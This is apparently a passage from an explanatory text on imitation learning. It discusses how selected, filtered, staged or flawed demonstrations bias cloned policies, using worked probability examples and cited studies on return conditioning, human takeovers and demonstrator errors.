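This remedy does not work for the siren. Whether the siren sounds at one moment is independent of whether it sounds at any other, so the driver's successive decisions agree only half the time, as they would if the driver were tossing a coin.

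## Demonstrations that are selected, staged or flawed

The siren misleads a learner because the records omit a variable. Records that include every relevant variable can still mislead if they omit some episodes. For instance, a robotics team might delete failed attempts, or a chess site might publish only the games its members won.

Let "kept" mean that a recorded decision ends up in the dataset. By Bayes' rule, the actions in the dataset follow

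P(a | s, kept) = P(a | s) × P(kept | s, a) ÷ P(kept | s).

A clone learns this selected policy instead of the demonstrator's actual policy, P(a | s). The last two factors cancel if every action in a state has the same chance of entering the dataset. Selection based only on the recorded state therefore leaves the policy unchanged, though it affects which states the clone is trained on. Selection based on what happened after the action usually changes the policy, because different actions lead to different results.

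Carefully choosing the states to demonstrate can even help a robot learn. *DISEIL* (2026) compares ways of deciding where a robot most needs further demonstrations, using the same expert and a budget of 20 demonstrations for each. On a simulated lifting task, its method reached 100 per cent success after nine extra demonstrations, while an existing method needed 17.

### Keeping only the winners

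Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always pays 5. Demonstrators choose each half the time and earn 3 on average. If someone keeps only the episodes that paid 10, the dataset contains nothing but gambles:

P(gamble | kept) = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

The clone always gambles and earns 1 on average. A learner that estimated payoffs from the same dataset would expect 10.

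Selecting episodes by payoff links the choice to the luck of the draw, even though nothing hidden affects both the choice and the payoff. Choice and luck are independent before selection, but both affect the payoff. For example, if someone keeps only the episodes that paid 5 or more, all the remaining gamblers were lucky, whereas only a tenth of those who played safe would have won the gamble.

The rule for keeping episodes determines whether the clone does better or worse than the demonstrators.

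| Episodes kept | How often the clone gambles | Clone's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 3.0 |
| Those that paid 5 or more | 9% | 4.6 |
| Those that paid 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Each with probability payoff ÷ 10 | 17% | 4.3 |

Filtering is safer when each episode either succeeds or fails and the goal is to succeed as often as possible. Suppose one action succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, and demonstrators choose them equally often without any private information. The better action accounts for 75 per cent of the successes, so a clone trained on those successes chooses it 75 per cent of the time. The clone's overall success rate is also 75 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the demonstrators.

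As Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, exact filtering of this kind never lowers the success rate, even in tasks with many steps. For a single decision, the relative gain is

(standard deviation of the actions' success rates ÷ their average)²,

which is (0.3 ÷ 0.6)² = 0.25 in this example. If the actions are nearly equal, filtering achieves little. With success rates of 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, it raises the average from 50 to 50.005 per cent, which is 1 per cent of the possible gain.

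Repeating the process helps, as it did when Douglas and colleagues retrained a model on its own winning card games. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated filtering approaches the best policy that uses only actions the original demonstrators sometimes took. But it can be slow. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, it would take 230 rounds, each with fresh data, before the learner chose the better one 99 per cent of the time.

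Russo's guarantee also holds for payoffs of different sizes when an episode's chance of staying in the dataset is proportional to its payoff, as in the last row of the table. Keeping only the episodes above a cut-off has no such guarantee. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options, of which one reliably gave a payoff of about 0.9 and the others averaged 0.5 but varied widely. Moderately high cut-offs improved the policy more than proportional filtering did. Very high cut-offs made it worse than the original policy, because the volatile options exceeded them more often than the reliable one did.

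Hidden confounding removes the guarantee altogether. In the clinic where physicians chose treatments by age, filtering the data for patients who recovered would leave only those who received treatment B, the worse treatment.

### Requesting a high return

Some methods apply the same selection without deleting any data. A Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) learns to predict each action from what has happened so far and the return, which is the total reward the episode went on to earn. The user then requests a high return, and the model takes the actions that accompanied such returns in the data. With unlimited data, this is equivalent to cloning only the episodes that earned the requested return. In the example above, requesting a return of 10 produces a policy that always gambles.

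Requesting 5 would solve the problem there, but sometimes no request works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, described here with an error rate of 0.1. A good action yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, but demonstrators choose it only 10 per cent of the time. The other 90 per cent of the time, they choose a bad action that yields 1 with probability 0.1. Each action then accounts for half of the rewards of 1. A policy that aims for 1 therefore chooses each with equal probability and averages 0.5, which is better than the demonstrators' 0.18 but well below the possible 0.9.

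They also prove that the policy's average return falls short of the requested one by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where ε is the chance that a step departs from its usual result, α is the share of episodes that earned the requested return, and H is the number of steps. (Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step.) With no randomness after the start, the policy delivers what the user requests. Even then, high returns may be so rare that the learner needs an enormous dataset. The method also cannot in general combine the good first half of one episode with the good second half of another, which methods based on estimated values can do.

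*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a choice among three actions, one that always pays 1 and two that are gambles. One gamble averages −2.5 but pays 1 half the time. A third of the episodes that paid exactly 1 came from this gamble, so a policy that aims for 1 picks it a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average. More data does not help, because the policy already matches how often each action appears among the episodes that paid 1, and that frequency does not reflect the action's average payoff. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists this as a basic limitation of the approach.

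Their remedy, ESPER, groups episodes by behaviour and replaces each episode's return with the average for its group. It trains the grouping so that knowing an episode's group does not help predict what the environment will do next, which prevents it from grouping lucky episodes separately. Ideally, all the gambles in the original example would form one group, with an average of 1, and the safe choices another, with an average of 5. Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with return conditioning and with CQL, which estimates the value of each action. The best possible score is 1, and each figure averages three runs.

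| | Gambling | Connect Four | The puzzle game 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return conditioning | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| CQL | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| ESPER | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) objects that ESPER accounts for luck in what happens next but not in the rewards, and that it can blend two very different behaviours with the same average return. The paper's method conditions on a learned description of the behaviour instead of a return. Training removes information about future rewards and states from this description, unless the history and the current action already supply it. A separate network then estimates the average return for each description, and the policy follows the one with the highest estimate.

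Another option is to condition on an estimate of how good an action is. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a version of the Decision Transformer that uses learned action values in place of returns. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. One network estimates at each moment how long the robot will take to finish. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with a label for whether each action improved on that estimate. It then acts with the label set to "improved". On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The label can still reflect luck, but only in the steps just after an action.

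Ortega and colleagues point out that hidden facts cause a further problem. The imitator itself chooses which outcome to request, so treating that request as evidence about the world is another form of self-delusion.

### Showing and doing

Demonstrators can also shape the record while they act, by performing for an audience. A cook teaching someone to prepare chicken may make a point of washing their hands where the learner can see. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) model the difference between showing a task to a learner and just doing it in *Showing versus Doing*, first presented at a conference in 2016.

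In their model, a person who is simply doing a task with reward R chooses better actions more often, much as a maximum-entropy expert does. An observer who sees a path j applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | j) ∝ P(j | R, doing) × P(R).

A person who is *showing* the task anticipates this inference and favours paths that make the true reward clear:

P(j | R, showing) ∝ P(R | j)^α.

The larger α is, the more strongly the person prefers the most informative path.

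Suppose someone starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three squares wide and two high, and wants to reach the top left corner. An observer knows only that the goal is one of the two top corners. Going up and then left takes as many steps as going left and then up, so a person doing the task takes each path with probability 0.45 and otherwise makes a mistake. Suppose also that someone heading for the top right corner would go up and then left by mistake with probability 0.08, and left and then up with probability 0.02. The observer then becomes 85 per cent sure of the goal after seeing the person go up first, and 96 per cent sure after seeing them go left first. With α = 10, a person showing the task goes left first 77 per cent of the time.

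Ho and colleagues tested this prediction online with 60 people, one of whom they excluded, on a larger grid with three possible goals. Half were in a "doing" group and earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The other half were in a "showing" group, and their bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching them. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the showing group took the more informative path in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group.

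In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and the demonstrators knew which. The group doing the task took efficient routes, which often revealed little about the colours. The group showing the task went out of their way to step on different safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the doing group, but the two groups won about the same number of points.

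A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that everyone was simply doing the task, inferred the rewards more accurately from the showing group. However, the researchers had restricted the algorithm to rewards of zero or less for coloured tiles. Without that restriction, it might have inferred that people were earning points by pacing on safe tiles. A behavioural clone would not benefit in the same way, because it would copy the detours.

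### Human takeovers

Robot developers often collect data by letting a robot work while a person watches and takes over when necessary. Whether the person's actions are recorded then depends on what has just happened. A gripper above a pen should move down if the run has gone smoothly, but after three failed grasps a person might take over and back it away to try another angle. If the dataset includes human actions only from takeovers, a clone that sees only the current image will learn to back away even when no grasp has failed.

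In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people take over from a robot and how well they then control it. Eight people experienced in operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the robot for about 40,000 of them. The researchers judged each action using a separately trained policy and its estimates of the time left to reach the goal.

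Just before people took over, the robot's progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed, but its current action was about as good as at other times. Earlier simulations had often assumed instead that people react to a bad action. On held-out data, a rule based on recent progress predicted 61 per cent of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on the current action. However, more than four in five of the progress rule's predictions were false alarms.

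The corrections were often poor. On the researchers' scale, the best available action scores 1, and an action that doubles the time left to reach the goal scores 2. Takeover actions averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. Depending on the participant, 52 to 70 per cent of corrections were better than what the robot was about to do. People also sometimes had a different solution in mind, such as grasping an object from the other side, so copying them could pull the robot between two workable plans.

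Their method, Q-OIL, therefore uses takeovers as hints about what to explore. The robot learns by reinforcement, with a bonus for the actions a person took and only a mild push to imitate them. A separate estimate of long-term value excludes the bonus, since otherwise the robot would learn to value the mistakes that prompt people to step in. With Q-OIL, a real two-armed robot put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials. It never completed the task with reinforcement learning that also imitated the takeovers but had no bonus. Each method had one training run on this task, supervised by a single person.

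### Which mistakes average out

Whether more data can correct a demonstrator's mistakes depends on whether they cancel out. Suppose a driver's recorded steering angle is

a = π(s) + b(s) + e,

where π(s) is the ideal angle, b(s) is a consistent error in that situation, and e is a random error that averages zero. A clone that minimises squared error learns π(s) + b(s). If e has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, its effect on the estimate shrinks to 0.4 degrees after 100 independent records of the same situation. But if the driver always turns 2 degrees too little in left-hand bends, the clone will too, however many bends it sees.

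When demonstrators choose between distinct actions, such as braking or not braking, a clone that copies the recorded frequencies repeats their random mistakes at the same rate. A clone that always takes the most common action avoids these mistakes, as long as the most common action is the right one. Averaging the demonstrated actions can also create an error that no demonstrator made. If half the drivers pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half pass it one metre to the right, their average path runs straight into it.

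Selecting demonstrations can turn random errors into systematic ones. Suppose a racing driver's steering errors average zero, but steering too far into a bend shortens the lap. If someone keeps only the fastest laps, most of the remaining errors will be towards the inside, and a policy cloned from those laps will learn to steer too far into bends.

Some systematic errors affect nearly everyone. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) cites a finding that unfamiliar remote controls make people four to seven times slower at everyday tasks. Collecting demonstrations from more people would not remove this bias. The learner cannot separate a person's goals from their biases using behaviour alone, so it needs some other information.

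Confidence labels are one possibility. If demonstrators rate each action from 0 to 1 and the learner weights the records accordingly, the clone's policy becomes proportional to

P(a | s) × average confidence in a.

This is the selection formula with confidence in place of the chance that a demonstration is kept. It reduces the influence of mistakes that people notice, such as a slip of the hand, but not of mistakes they make confidently, such as always braking late in the belief that this is correct.

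Rankings can show which direction is better. If someone ranks three laps at 50, 55 and 60 km/h by speed, fastest first, a learner can infer that faster is better and try 65, whereas a clone would average the three speeds. But a ranking does not show how much better one result is than another. A gamble that pays 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 100 beats a safe payment of 5 in 90 per cent of comparisons, although it loses 1 on average. Robot developers already use comparisons to sort demonstrations of mixed quality. *ALIGN* (2026) describes a system that learns from pairs of moments how much better one is than the other, then reduces the result to a good or bad label for the policy.

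People can use instructions to tell the learner which features matter. Zhu and colleagues asked 34 people, most with little or no experience developing AI, to teach a simulated racing car. Half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. The others could also type instructions such as "Stay within the grey track". A language model turned the instructions into a simple program, and the demonstrations set its numerical values.

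The two groups' cars were about equally fast on the training track, averaging 51.5 with instructions and 49.6 without, in the study's units. But the group with instructions used 44 per cent less demonstration data, and its cars were faster by 8 to 11 units on new tracks, from awkward starting positions and with random disturbances. A program that the language model wrote without instructions did worse, so the participants' instructions contributed to the result.

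However, the instructions did not correct the demonstrations. If someone typed "go fast" but drove slowly, the car would learn to drive at that person's speed when told to "go fast".
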